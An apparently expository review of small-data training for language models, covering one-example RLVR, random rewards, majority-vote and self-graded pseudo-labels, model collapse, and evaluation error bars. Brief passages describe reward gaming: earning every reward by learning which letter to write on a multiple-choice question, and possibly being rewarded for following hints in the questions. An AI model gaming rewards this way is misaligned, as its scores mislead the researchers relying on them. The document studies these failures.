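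Researchers disagree about how much the choice of problem matters. *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026) describes one-example training as highly sensitive to this choice and proposes a way to select the problem. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, Qwen scored 65.2% on MATH500 with a carefully selected mathematics problem, and 58.7% and 63.0% with randomly chosen ones. Llama gained little from any of them.

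### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If training on one problem mainly brings out skills the model already has, the reward might not even have to be correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, according to the later version of the paper.

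Clipping, a safeguard in GRPO, may be part of the explanation. It stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the probability exceeds its old value by a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024, while a token at 0.9 never reaches it, because the limit would be 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Shao and colleagues show that clipping can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do, even when the reward contains no information. One thing this Qwen model already tends to do is reason in computer code.

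The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sets out two competing explanations for the gains from random rewards. The first is that the test problems were in the pre-training data (contamination). Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. The second explanation is that any sufficiently strong model can improve with random rewards, because the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains and some models from other families improve too.

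Contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues found no sign that either of their models had memorised the Operation questions, yet random rewards raised Qwen's score on them from 27.2% to 53.6%. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with random tokens, keeping only an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With random rewards, a partly trained OLMo-2 model's score on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn, so the models must already have had the ability.

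Random rewards are much less useful on tasks that are hard for the model. On SynLogic, they raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 10.2% and lowered Llama's from 0.8% to zero, while correct rewards raised the scores to 42.6% and 21.0%. For a scientific task with few solvable problems, having correct answers therefore matters more than the experiments with Qwen on mathematics suggest.

### Six hundred critiques of one problem

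Stronger models can turn a single problem into a larger supervised dataset. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, had ten open models write ten solutions each to the sail problem. Seven commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then critiqued every solution. The team kept 600 critiques after filtering and used ordinary SFT to train a small model to write the critique when given the problem and a solution.

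The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics tests. The figures for reinforcement learning come from the one-example experiments described above.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.1 | 17.5 | 27.3 |
| Before training, stricter evaluation | 25.0 | | 32.2 |
| SFT on 600 correct solutions to the problem | 18.5 | 15.4 | 22.9 |
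| Reinforcement learning on the problem | 33.8 | 19.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on 600 critiques | 32.8 | 21.7 | 42.2 |

The same seven commercial models wrote both the critiques and the 600 correct solutions, so the type of text made the difference. Critiques of right and wrong solutions cover many errors and explain why they are wrong, whereas 600 correct solutions to one problem are much alike. Under the stricter evaluation, the 7-billion-parameter model's gain falls from 14.9 to 10.0 points. Training took about five GPU-hours, not counting the compute used to generate the solutions and critiques, compared with more than 120 for reinforcement learning.

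The training used only one problem, but the critiques contain about 370,000 tokens written by much stronger models. Training on them is a form of distillation, and it needs teachers that can distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. If the best available models get a calculation wrong, their critiques could teach the small model the same mistake.

### New ability or better reliability?

These experiments are part of a wider dispute over whether RLVR can add abilities or only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Most of the evidence comes from comparing pass@k before and after training for large $k$, to see whether the trained model solves problems that the original cannot solve in many attempts.

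The case for sharpening began with a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the gap between original and trained models often shrinks when both get the same number of attempts. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the original could solve and gained 5.4% that it could not.

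The same kind of result can support either side. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with RLVR on grade-school problems. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They interpret this as sharpening, because the original model could already solve nearly every problem within 256 attempts. They also found that planted reasoning errors were no easier to detect from the model's internal activity after training than before. But sharpening alone would not be expected to raise pass@256.

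Stronger evidence for new ability comes from training on problems that the model seems unable to solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that the original model failed 256 times became solvable after training. Part of this change could be luck, because a model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt still fails 256 times in a row 46% of the time. In a second experiment that avoids this objection, training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight initial attempts raised pass@256 over whole test sets, while training on easier problems could lower it.

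In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after SFT on the same questions improved pass@1 but not pass@32, while reinforcement learning without the SFT stage improved both. The researchers suggest that the model had already seen the solutions in SFT, so reinforcement learning could only refine them.

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these findings. They first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then trained it further with GRPO. Practice on common digits reduced the range of images it could classify within several attempts. Practice on rare digits first widened that range, then narrowed it as the network forgot the common ones. They argue that language models behave similarly. Forgetting hides the gains on hard problems in subjects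 that pre-training covered well, but the gains show in unfamiliar subjects because there is less to forget.

For a scientist, the distinction depends on how many attempts are practical. The model trained on Matsubara sums already solved the sunrise diagram about once in 10,000 attempts after its first stage, so the rise to 50% was technically sharpening. But a physicist limited to ten attempts would have had almost no chance of getting a correct answer before that rise, and would be almost certain to get one after it.

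### Starting from almost no successes

On many scientific tasks, a small model's success rate starts close to zero. The table shows the consequences for training on one problem, with 1,024 attempts per step in groups of eight.

| Success rate before training | Groups with at least one success | Successes expected per step |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 39% | 61 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.1 |

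At a success rate of 0.01%, a run would take about ten steps to produce its first success. That success would have an advantage of +2.65 in its group, so training would reinforce it strongly even if the model got the answer right by luck. A laboratory can estimate the success rate before training, but it needs many attempts, since even 100 failures in a row are compatible with a rate of up to 3%.

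If the model can do the separate steps but not combine them, practice on easier problems of the same kind can help it solve the hard one, as it did for the sunrise diagram. But Woodward and colleagues' student model barely improved on hard quantum field theory problems after GRPO on about a thousand easy ones. If the model lacks a fact or a method, it may first have to learn it some other way. Tu and colleagues report that supplying the knowledge through SFT or distillation, then using RLVR to select among solutions, usually beats GRPO alone.

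Multiple-choice questions can hide the problem. Even if a model only guesses among four options, about 90% of its groups of attempts contain both right and wrong answers, so there appears to be plenty of signal for training. But when the model trains on a single question, it can earn every reward by learning which letter to write.

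## What happens when a model trains repeatedly on answers nobody has checked?

A laboratory with 30 expert-checked problems may have thousands more questions without an answer key, from old exams, lecture notes or its own work. A model can answer these questions and select which answers to train on by taking a vote among its samples or grading its own solutions. Both methods can raise accuracy, mostly by making the model give its usual answer more consistently, but they also do this when the usual answer is wrong.

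### Training on the most common answer

Majority voting is the simplest substitute for an answer key. The model answers each question many times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Huang, Gu and colleagues tried this on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2023). They sampled 32 chains of reasoning per question, kept every chain that ended in the most common answer, and trained the model on those chains with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The table shows percentage accuracy on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and two sets of multiple-choice science questions.

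| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain, before training | 56.5 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Vote among many chains, before training | 74.4 | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| One chain, after training | 73.5 | 88.3 | 93.0 |
| Vote among many chains, after training | 82.1 | 89.8 | 94.4 |

After training, a single chain was about as accurate as the vote had been before, so the training had in effect stored the vote in the weights. This worked because PaLM's answers were more often right when more of its chains agreed on them. The method also worked when PaLM started from only ten real GSM8K questions and wrote further questions itself. Training on those raised its single-chain accuracy to 66.2%. Huang and colleagues expected the method to suit large models best, and a 20-billion-parameter model did gain less.

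Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) repeats the majority vote throughout training. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 attempts per question, treated the most common answer as correct and trained the model with GRPO. The current model produces the labels, so they can improve as it does. The team trained on the test questions without their answers, so the scores show how well a model adapts to a known set of questions. However, training on one mathematics test also raised scores on the others.

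| Accuracy before → after (%) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains were large in mathematics and small in science. Some of the mathematics gain probably has little to do with voting, since Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21 points with random rewards alone. When Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on each difficulty level separately, it gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. Its responses to the easiest problems also shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 600, which suggests it had learned to stop once it had an answer.

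### Right rewards from wrong labels

TTRL improved models even on AIME 2024, where the majority vote it used as a label was usually wrong. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training, only 37% of its labels were correct, but 92% of its rewards were. Its answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total. When the label is wrong, an attempt that ends in a different wrong number still correctly gets no reward, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

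The 92% is less reassuring than it looks, because when the label is wrong, every attempt that earns a reward is wrong too. GRPO also gives these attempts extra weight. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, show that if a fraction $f$ of a group matches the label, each matching attempt has an advantage of

$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

A rewarded attempt has an advantage of 0.5 when four fifths of the attempts agree and 2.2 when only a sixth agree, so it has the strongest effect when the vote is least trustworthy.

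Lucky hits are also rarer in multiple-choice tests. Suppose 30% of attempts choose the correct option, 40% choose one wrong option, and 15% choose each of the other two. The most popular wrong option becomes the label, so only the 30% of attempts that chose the other two wrong options are scored correctly, by getting no reward. This may partly explain why TTRL helped so little on GPQA.

### When a misconception wins the vote

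Suppose a question asks for the pH of hydrochloric acid at $10^{-8}$ moles per litre. The correct answer is 6.98, because at this dilution the hydrogen ions from the water itself matter. A common mistake is to take the negative logarithm of the acid's concentration and answer 8, which would make the acid alkaline. Suppose a model answers 8 in 60% of its attempts and 6.98 in the rest.

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer, 8, in 60% of its attempts at a problem and the correct answer in the other 40%. A majority vote selects 8 about 79% of the time with 15 attempts and 95% of the time with 63. If GRPO rewards attempts for matching that vote, and a group has the same 60/40 split, each attempt that answers 8 gets an advantage of +0.82 and each correct attempt gets −1.22. If every round of training doubles the odds of answering 8, its share grows from 60% to 75%, then 86%, then 92%, so the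 model becomes more consistent but less accurate.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this error from bad luck in sampling. Take a question with two possible answers, and let $\rho$ be the probability that an attempt is correct. With $m$ attempts, the chance that the vote misses the model's true favourite is at most

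$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

More attempts can make this chance arbitrarily small, but they don't help if the model's most likely answer is wrong. The votes don't reveal the error either, because a wrong answer can win by as large a majority as a right one.

Training methods can therefore guard against weak majorities, but not against strong majorities that are wrong. Yan and colleagues reward an answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 points. The wrong pH would pass this test, with 60% of the votes and a 20-point lead. They also penalise answers that are both rare and written with high uncertainty. Their method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2025 to 26.9%, compared with 16.8% for TTRL, but both methods scored about 25% on GPQA.

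Wang and colleagues instead make smaller updates on questions where the vote is weak. They report accuracy at the end of training rather than at its peak, because without an answer key nobody can tell when to stop training to catch the peak. By that measure, TTRL cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on university-level mathematics questions from 39.5% to 10.9%, while their method raised it to 45.3%. On GPQA Diamond, both methods left the five tested models between one percentage point below and five above their starting accuracy.

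*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison and found the same rise and fall with other rewards that a model derives from its own outputs, including its confidence in each token. All such rewards push a model towards its initial preferences. Careful tuning did not prevent the decline, which began earlier or later depending on how well the model's initial confidence matched the correctness of its answers.

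Training on small sets of questions, however, did not collapse, even when every initial majority answer was wrong. This may be because the model soon gives the same answer every time to each question, which leaves GRPO nothing to reinforce. The method is safer for a set of dozens of questions, but the answers can still be wrong.

### Three checks on every solution

A model can also grade its own solutions one at a time. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, a Qwen3 model writes eight solutions to each question and then puts each one through three checks:

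1. For cycle consistency, the model sees only the solution and guesses what question it answers. It then compares its guess with the real question.
2. For factual errors, it looks for wrong facts, faulty arithmetic and flawed logic.
3. For correctness, it works out its own reference solution and rejects anything incomplete or wrong.

The model runs each of three checks five times, and a solution has to pass all fifteen runs. The first solution to pass for each question goes into the training set, and the model then goes through one round of supervised fine-tuning on that set. Keeping every accepted solution instead of only the first lowered the average gain in mathematics from 8.4 to 4.9 points, perhaps because it gave easy questions too much weight.

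The science version started from 26,041 questions with their answers removed. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after training, measured on GPQA Diamond and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects.

| | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.7 → 26.4 | 12.3 → 11.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.8 → 60.4 | 8.5 → 10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1 → 63.1 | 8.7 → 12.0 |

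The smallest model rose from well below chance to about chance on GPQA, so it may only have learned to give a usable answer. The 4-billion-parameter model's gain of 9.6 points is more convincing, but training on unfiltered solutions alone gained 5.3 points. The researchers tried nine combinations of sample size and filter strictness, and six did worse on GPQA than no filter. The checks may therefore have added little in science.

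Filtering clearly helped in programming. On one test, training on unfiltered solutions lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 45.1% to 43.0%, while training on filtered ones raised it to 49.0%. In mathematics, the three checks together raised accuracy by 8.4 points on average, compared with 4.9 points for a single question about correctness, also asked five times.

Requiring unanimity works well if the verdicts are independent. Suppose a sound solution has a 95% chance of a favorable verdict each time, and a flawed one has a 60% chance. Then 46% of the sound solutions pass all fifteen, compared with about one in 2,000 of the flawed ones. But the same model gives all fifteen verdicts. If it usually calculates a pH of 8 for the dilute acid, its reference solution in the third check will usually give 8 too. The cycle check won't catch the mistake either, because the solution addresses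 the right question.

The method did use some answer keys, since the researchers chose when to stop training by testing on labelled exam and olympiad problems. They ran only one round, so the gains are no evidence that more rounds would help.

### Weighting attempts by the model's own judgement

Reliability–Uncertainty Self-Distillation (RUSD) repeats the judging throughout training. The method, from *Learning from Self-Generated Responses* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), adapts self-distillation to questions that have no reference solution. The teacher copy receives the student's finished attempt instead of a solution, with a warning that the attempt may be misleading. It therefore scores each token with the whole attempt in its context.

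A frozen copy of the original model grades each attempt from 1 to 5, which helps to set how much the attempt counts. Let $s$ be the most probable grade, $H$ the entropy (spread) of the judge's probabilities over the five grades, and $u$ the student's average uncertainty about its tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight on the attempt is

$$w = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{s-1}{4}\left(1 - \frac{H}{\log 5}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\,u.$$

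If the judge assigns a 56% probability to grade 5 and 44% to grade 4, the attempt is graded 5, but the judge's confidence is only 0.57. If the student's uncertainty is 0.17, the attempt's weight is 0.37. Attempts get the most weight when the judge gives them a high grade with high confidence and the student's uncertainty in writing them was high.

Pan and colleagues trained low-rank adapters for 150 steps of 32 questions each. The table shows accuracy in per cent on GPQA Diamond, on SciBench (a set of university science problems) and averaged over eleven tests.

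| | GPQA Diamond | SciBench | Eleven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 41.2 | 35.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, after RUSD | 52.8 | 70.7 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 62.1 | 75.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, after RUSD | 64.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

The smaller model's gains are probably inflated. The untrained Qwen3-4B scored 50.8% on GPQA Diamond in *Self-Verified Distillation*, almost ten points more than in the RUSD experiments, so part of RUSD's gain may be accuracy the model already had under other test settings.

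The judge also contributed little. Weighting by the student's uncertainty alone gave an average of 69.9%, compared with 70.5% for the full formula. Using only the judge's grade gave 68.4%. One reason is that the judge was lenient, giving a 4 or 5 to at least 99% of the completed attempts in three samples taken during training. Its confidence was more informative than its grade. On 200 responses, the judge's grade alone explained 21% of the variation in grades from GPT-5.6 Sol, while its grade and confidence together explained 59%. The grades from GPT-5.6 Sol were not checked against correct answers either.

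Training past step 150 made the 4-billion-parameter model worse, with average accuracy falling from a peak of 70.5% to 68.0% by step 300. Meanwhile, the judge's confidence in the attempts kept rising and the student's uncertainty kept falling, so someone without labelled test questions would have thought the model was still improving.

### When can a model judge better than it generates?

Self-grading improves the training data if the model accepts correct solutions more readily than wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of correct solutions before the filter and $p'$ the share after it. If the filter accepts a fraction $a$ of the correct solutions and a fraction $b$ of the wrong ones, then

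$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Filtering solutions with even a mediocre judge can make the training data much more accurate. If 20% of the solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 60% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, then 60% of the accepted solutions are correct. If the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate, filtering only shrinks the dataset.

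A judge that is good on average can still do harm on particular questions. Suppose the model accepts a pH of 8 for the dilute acid 90% of the time and the correct answer, 6.98, only 30% of the time. If 40% of the generated solutions are correct, only about 18% of the accepted ones will be. Training on the accepted solutions makes the mistake more common in the next round, and if the updated model also serves as judge, its judgments may get worse. Freezing the judge prevents it from getting worse but leaves its original errors in place.

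A model can judge answers better than it can produce them when judging is a different and easier task. Substituting a proposed root into an equation takes less skill than finding the root, and counting the atoms in a proposed molecule is easier than designing one. Judging may have no advantage when a question depends on a single fact. A model that doesn't know a compound's melting point can't tell whether a proposed value is right, however many times it checks.

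The experiments fit this explanation, although none tested it directly on science questions. The self-checks clearly helped in programming and mathematics but not reliably on GPQA, where many questions depend on specialised facts. He and colleagues also tried rewards from self-verification on tasks where checking is easier than solving. Accuracy kept improving without the later decline, but they call this evidence preliminary.

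A stricter judge also rejects more of the sound solutions, so it needs more attempts to choose from. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, increasing the number of repeats from three to five cut the average mathematics gain from 3.6 to 1.5 points with one solution per question, but raised it from 4.1 to 8.4 points with eight.

### How repeated sampling loses information

Repeated training can also damage a model that has no misconceptions, because a finite sample never represents its source exactly. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues used the term "model collapse" for the decline that occurs when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new training set, and trained the next generation on that. Over several generations, the models got worse at predicting real text. Keeping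 10% of the original data in each generation reduced the damage.

The simplest example uses a normal distribution. Draw $n$ numbers from it, estimate the mean and variance by maximum likelihood, draw $n$ new numbers from the estimated distribution, and repeat. The estimated variance is too small by a factor of $1 - 1/n$ on average, so after $t$ rounds

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2.$$

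With 50 numbers per round, about 67% of the variance is left after 20 rounds, compared with 98% for 1,000 numbers and 36% for 20. These are averages, raised by a few runs with unusually large variances. A typical run with $n = 50$ keeps only about 44%. The mean also drifts, and after 20 rounds it is typically more than half of the original standard deviation from where it started.

Correct but uncommon methods of solving a problem can also disappear this way. This can happen in a single round of self-training, and each further round leaves fewer of these methods to recover.

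### Keeping the real data

Shumailov and colleagues replaced most or all of the training data in each generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that researchers would normally keep the old data and add to them. They proved that, in linear regression, the test error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old each time, but never exceeds $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.64$ times its first-generation value if the data accumulate. In their experiments, small language models and models that generate molecular structures behaved similarly.

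The normal distribution shows why. If each round adds $n$ new numbers to all the earlier ones, the new numbers make up a smaller and smaller share of the total. The expected variance in round $i$ then shrinks by a factor of

$$1 - \frac{1}{n\,i^2}$$

instead of $1 - 1/n$. For $n = 50$, about 97% of the variance remains however many rounds follow.

A bounded error can still be large. *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, showed that in a regression model even a small fixed share of generated data can stop accuracy from improving as the dataset grows. Generated data also cannot correct the original error. A mean estimated from 20 real numbers is typically off by about 22% of a standard deviation, and drawing more numbers from that estimate, however many, will not bring it closer to the true mean.

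Filtering the generated data can also help. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), by Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, tested this on a small model that calculates the eigenvalues of matrices and on a language model that summarises news. Both got worse when trained on unfiltered generated data, but filtering with even an imperfect verifier could prevent the decline. In a simplified classification problem with unlimited data, the paper found a sharp threshold. Training succeeds if correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering, which in the notation above means $a\,p > b\,(1-p)$.

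The more recent experiments on reasoning differ somewhat from these studies. TTRL and RUSD keep real questions throughout and generate only the answers, so the subject matter can't drift as freely as in Shumailov and colleagues' text. But they still replace old answers with new ones, and no outside check corrects the errors. The declines that He and colleagues and Pan and colleagues observed came with growing confidence, so self-reinforcement probably contributed more to them than the kind of sampling loss seen in the normal distribution.

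### When only dozens of examples are real

If a laboratory has 30 checked problems and adds 30 generated ones per round, the checked problems make up less than 5% of the data after 20 rounds. Repeating them more often would raise their share, but also the risk that the model memorises them. They are also too few to cover most misconceptions that might matter. A checked problem about dilute acids corrects the pH mistake, but not an equally common mistake in another part of chemistry.

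The checked problems may be more useful for testing the judge than for training. The laboratory can have the model solve and grade them, then compare its verdicts with the answer key to estimate $a$ and $b$. The estimates will be rough, because a judge that rejects wrong solutions to all 30 problems could still accept up to about 10% of wrong solutions in general. But the test would reveal a judge that accepts nearly everything, like the one in RUSD, before the laboratory trains on thousands of its verdicts.

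## How can one tell whether small-data training worked?

A researcher who has trained a model on a few dozen problems often has only a few dozen more to test it on. On a test that small, chance can produce a gain of ten points. Hints in the questions or overlap between training and test problems can do the same.

### What 80 questions can resolve

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger supply of similar questions. The aim is to estimate the model's accuracy on the whole supply. If a model tries $n$ questions once each and gets a fraction $\bar s$ right, the standard error is

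$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar s\,(1-\bar s)}{n}},$$

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. At 50% accuracy, that is ±11 points with 80 questions. It is ±18 points with the 30 questions of an AIME competition, ±7 with the 198 of GPQA Diamond and ±3 with 1,000.

Trying each question several times helps only up to a point. With $K$ attempts per question,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right),$$

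where $V_{\text{questions}}$ is the variance of the model's success rate from one question to another, and $V_{\text{answers}}$ is the average variance of single attempts at the same question. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these are 1/12 and 1/6. The interval for 80 questions then shrinks from ±11 points with one attempt to ±7.5 with five and ±6.4 with 100. It can't fall below ±6.3, because more attempts don't make up for an unrepresentative choice of questions.

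Lowering the temperature to zero doesn't help either. The model then always gives its most likely answer, so on a true-or-false question a 60% success rate becomes 100% and a 40% rate becomes 0%. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions.

The uncertainties in the quantum field theory study include the variation between answers to the same problem, but not the variation between problems. Woodward and colleagues report 39.4 ± 1.8% for the untrained model on their 80 Easy problems. They made 100 attempts at each problem, then repeatedly drew five of them at random and recalculated the score. The 1.8 is therefore the standard deviation of a five-attempt score on these particular problems. It implies that $V_{\text{answers}}$ is about 0.13, which leaves about 0.11 for $V_{\text{questions}}$. For new problems of the same kind, the 95% interval around 39.4% is about ±7 points,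 even with all 100 attempts.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Comparing models question by question removes some of this uncertainty, because both models are tested on the same easy and hard questions. Suppose a model gets 40 of 80 questions right before training and 48 after, a gain of 10 percentage points. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives an interval of about ±15 points. If training fixed ten questions and broke two, the paired interval is ±8, so the gain is probably real. If training fixed 20 and broke 12, the interval is ±14 and the gain may be luck. Both cases give the same totals, so readers can't tell them apart if a paper reports only totals.

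The same reasoning shows in advance what a test can detect. Miller's formula for the smallest true difference that a paired comparison will usually find is

$$\delta = 2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + 2V_{\text{answers}}/K}{n}},$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' success rates. The factor 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The table gives $\delta$ in percentage points for evenly spread success rates with a correlation of 0.5 between the models.

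| Questions | 1 attempt each | 5 attempts each | 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33 | 20 | 15 |
| 80 | 20 | 12 | 9 |
| 198 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

A model and its own fine-tuned version may agree more closely than this, which would lower the figures. Even so, a test of 80 questions is best suited to detecting large effects. In the physics study, the gains on new Easy problems, 14.7 points from GRPO and 19.0 from SFT, are well above the limit, but SFT's 4.3-point lead over GRPO is well below it.

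A test with related questions is less precise than its size suggests. Suppose a laboratory makes 80 test questions by changing the numbers in 16 originals, and the model solves either all five versions of an original or none. The test is then only as precise as one with 16 unrelated questions, and the confidence interval for its score is ±24 points. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

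### Repeating the training and the test

Testing a trained model with more attempts and more questions measures that model more precisely, but it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on physics questions four times with each of two methods. SDPO averaged 73.1% and GRPO 72.4%, with standard deviations between runs of 4.3 and 5.2 points. With only one run of each, either method could easily have come out seven points ahead. Tu and colleagues propose that claims about reinforcement learning should rest on at least three runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random draws).

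A model's score can also change from one run to the next. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and scores on small mathematics competitions varied by 5 to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, and changing the temperature shifted scores by up to 15. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small and choosing the best sampling settings for each model separately.

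Some published gains disappeared under these conditions. Open-RS3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, reportedly scored 46.7% on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7% for Open-RS3 and 28.7% for the model it was trained from, and Tu and colleagues independently measured 30.9% for Open-RS3. However, in six of the 14 cases that Tu and colleagues re-tested under standard settings, the new score was higher than the published one.

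### The cost of choosing a checkpoint

Training usually saves many checkpoints, and picking the one with the best test score makes that score too high. If ten checkpoints are equally good, the best of their noisy scores will be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true score on average. That is about 3 points with 80 problems like those in the physics study and five attempts at each, and about 12 points with 20 such problems and one attempt at each.

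Woodward and colleagues avoided most of this. They chose the GRPO checkpoint at step 2,200 by its score on the 80 Easy test problems, with 32 attempts at each, and then made 100 fresh attempts at each for the final result. Fresh attempts remove the effect of lucky answers during selection, but the checkpoint may still suit those 80 problems better than others. They also used these problems to identify which teacher produced the best SFT student, so SFT's score has a similar advantage. The human-written problems are a fairer test of the GRPO checkpoint because they played no part in choosing it.

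The SFT loss is a poor measure of how well a model solves problems. In the physics study, the student's loss showed signs of overtraining from about step 100, but its accuracy on new Easy problems kept rising, from 44.6% to 58.4%. Stopping training then would have lost most of the gain.

A laboratory with 50 expert problems could use 30 for training, ten for choosing a checkpoint and ten for the final test, but a score on ten problems is uncertain by about 30 points either way. Cross-validation lets the laboratory test on all 50. It divides the problems into five groups of ten and trains five models, each on four of the groups, then tests each model on the group it has not seen. This reduces the uncertainty to about 14 points either way, or slightly more because the five models share most of their training data. The combined score measures how well the training method works, not how well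 any one of the models performs.

Five SFT runs of a few hours each are practical, but five GRPO runs like the one in physics would take 3,200 GPU-hours. If that is too much, the laboratory can fix the number of steps in advance, or use generated problems to choose the checkpoint and save the expert problems for the final test.

### Hints in the questions

A large and careful test will still mislead if the questions give away part of the answer. Physicists use different conventions for the same calculation. For example, the square of a particle's momentum is $m^2$ under one common choice of signs and $-m^2$ under another. A program that compares numbers would mark a correct answer wrong if it used a different convention from the reference answer, so Woodward and colleagues had the question generator add a note on conventions wherever a problem needed one.

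In a few problems, the note revealed so much of the method that the task became trivial. The team noticed this only after the GRPO run. When they corrected the notes, the trained model's score on the Easy test problems fell from about 60% to 54%. The untrained model would also have scored higher with the hints, so the six-point drop doesn't measure how much the gain from training was overstated. But if the training problems contained similar notes, GRPO may have rewarded the model for following hints as well as for doing physics. Woodward and colleagues now recommend using one fixed list of conventions for all problems, so that the generator can't adapt it to a particular solution.

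### Test problems the model has already seen

Test problems can leak into training in two ways when a language model writes the training questions. The small model may have been pre-trained on the textbook or paper that a test problem is based on. Or the question generator may have been trained on that source and reproduced parts of it in the training set. Removing exact copies of test problems from the training set leaves reworded copies in.

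If the small model already remembers a test problem, its score is higher both before and after training, so the gain may change little. If the problem leaks in through the generator, only the score after training rises, which looks like learning. TPBench, the private physics set, avoids both kinds of leakage, so GRPO's similar gain there is evidence against leakage, though weak evidence, because with 57 problems the gain is uncertain by several points.

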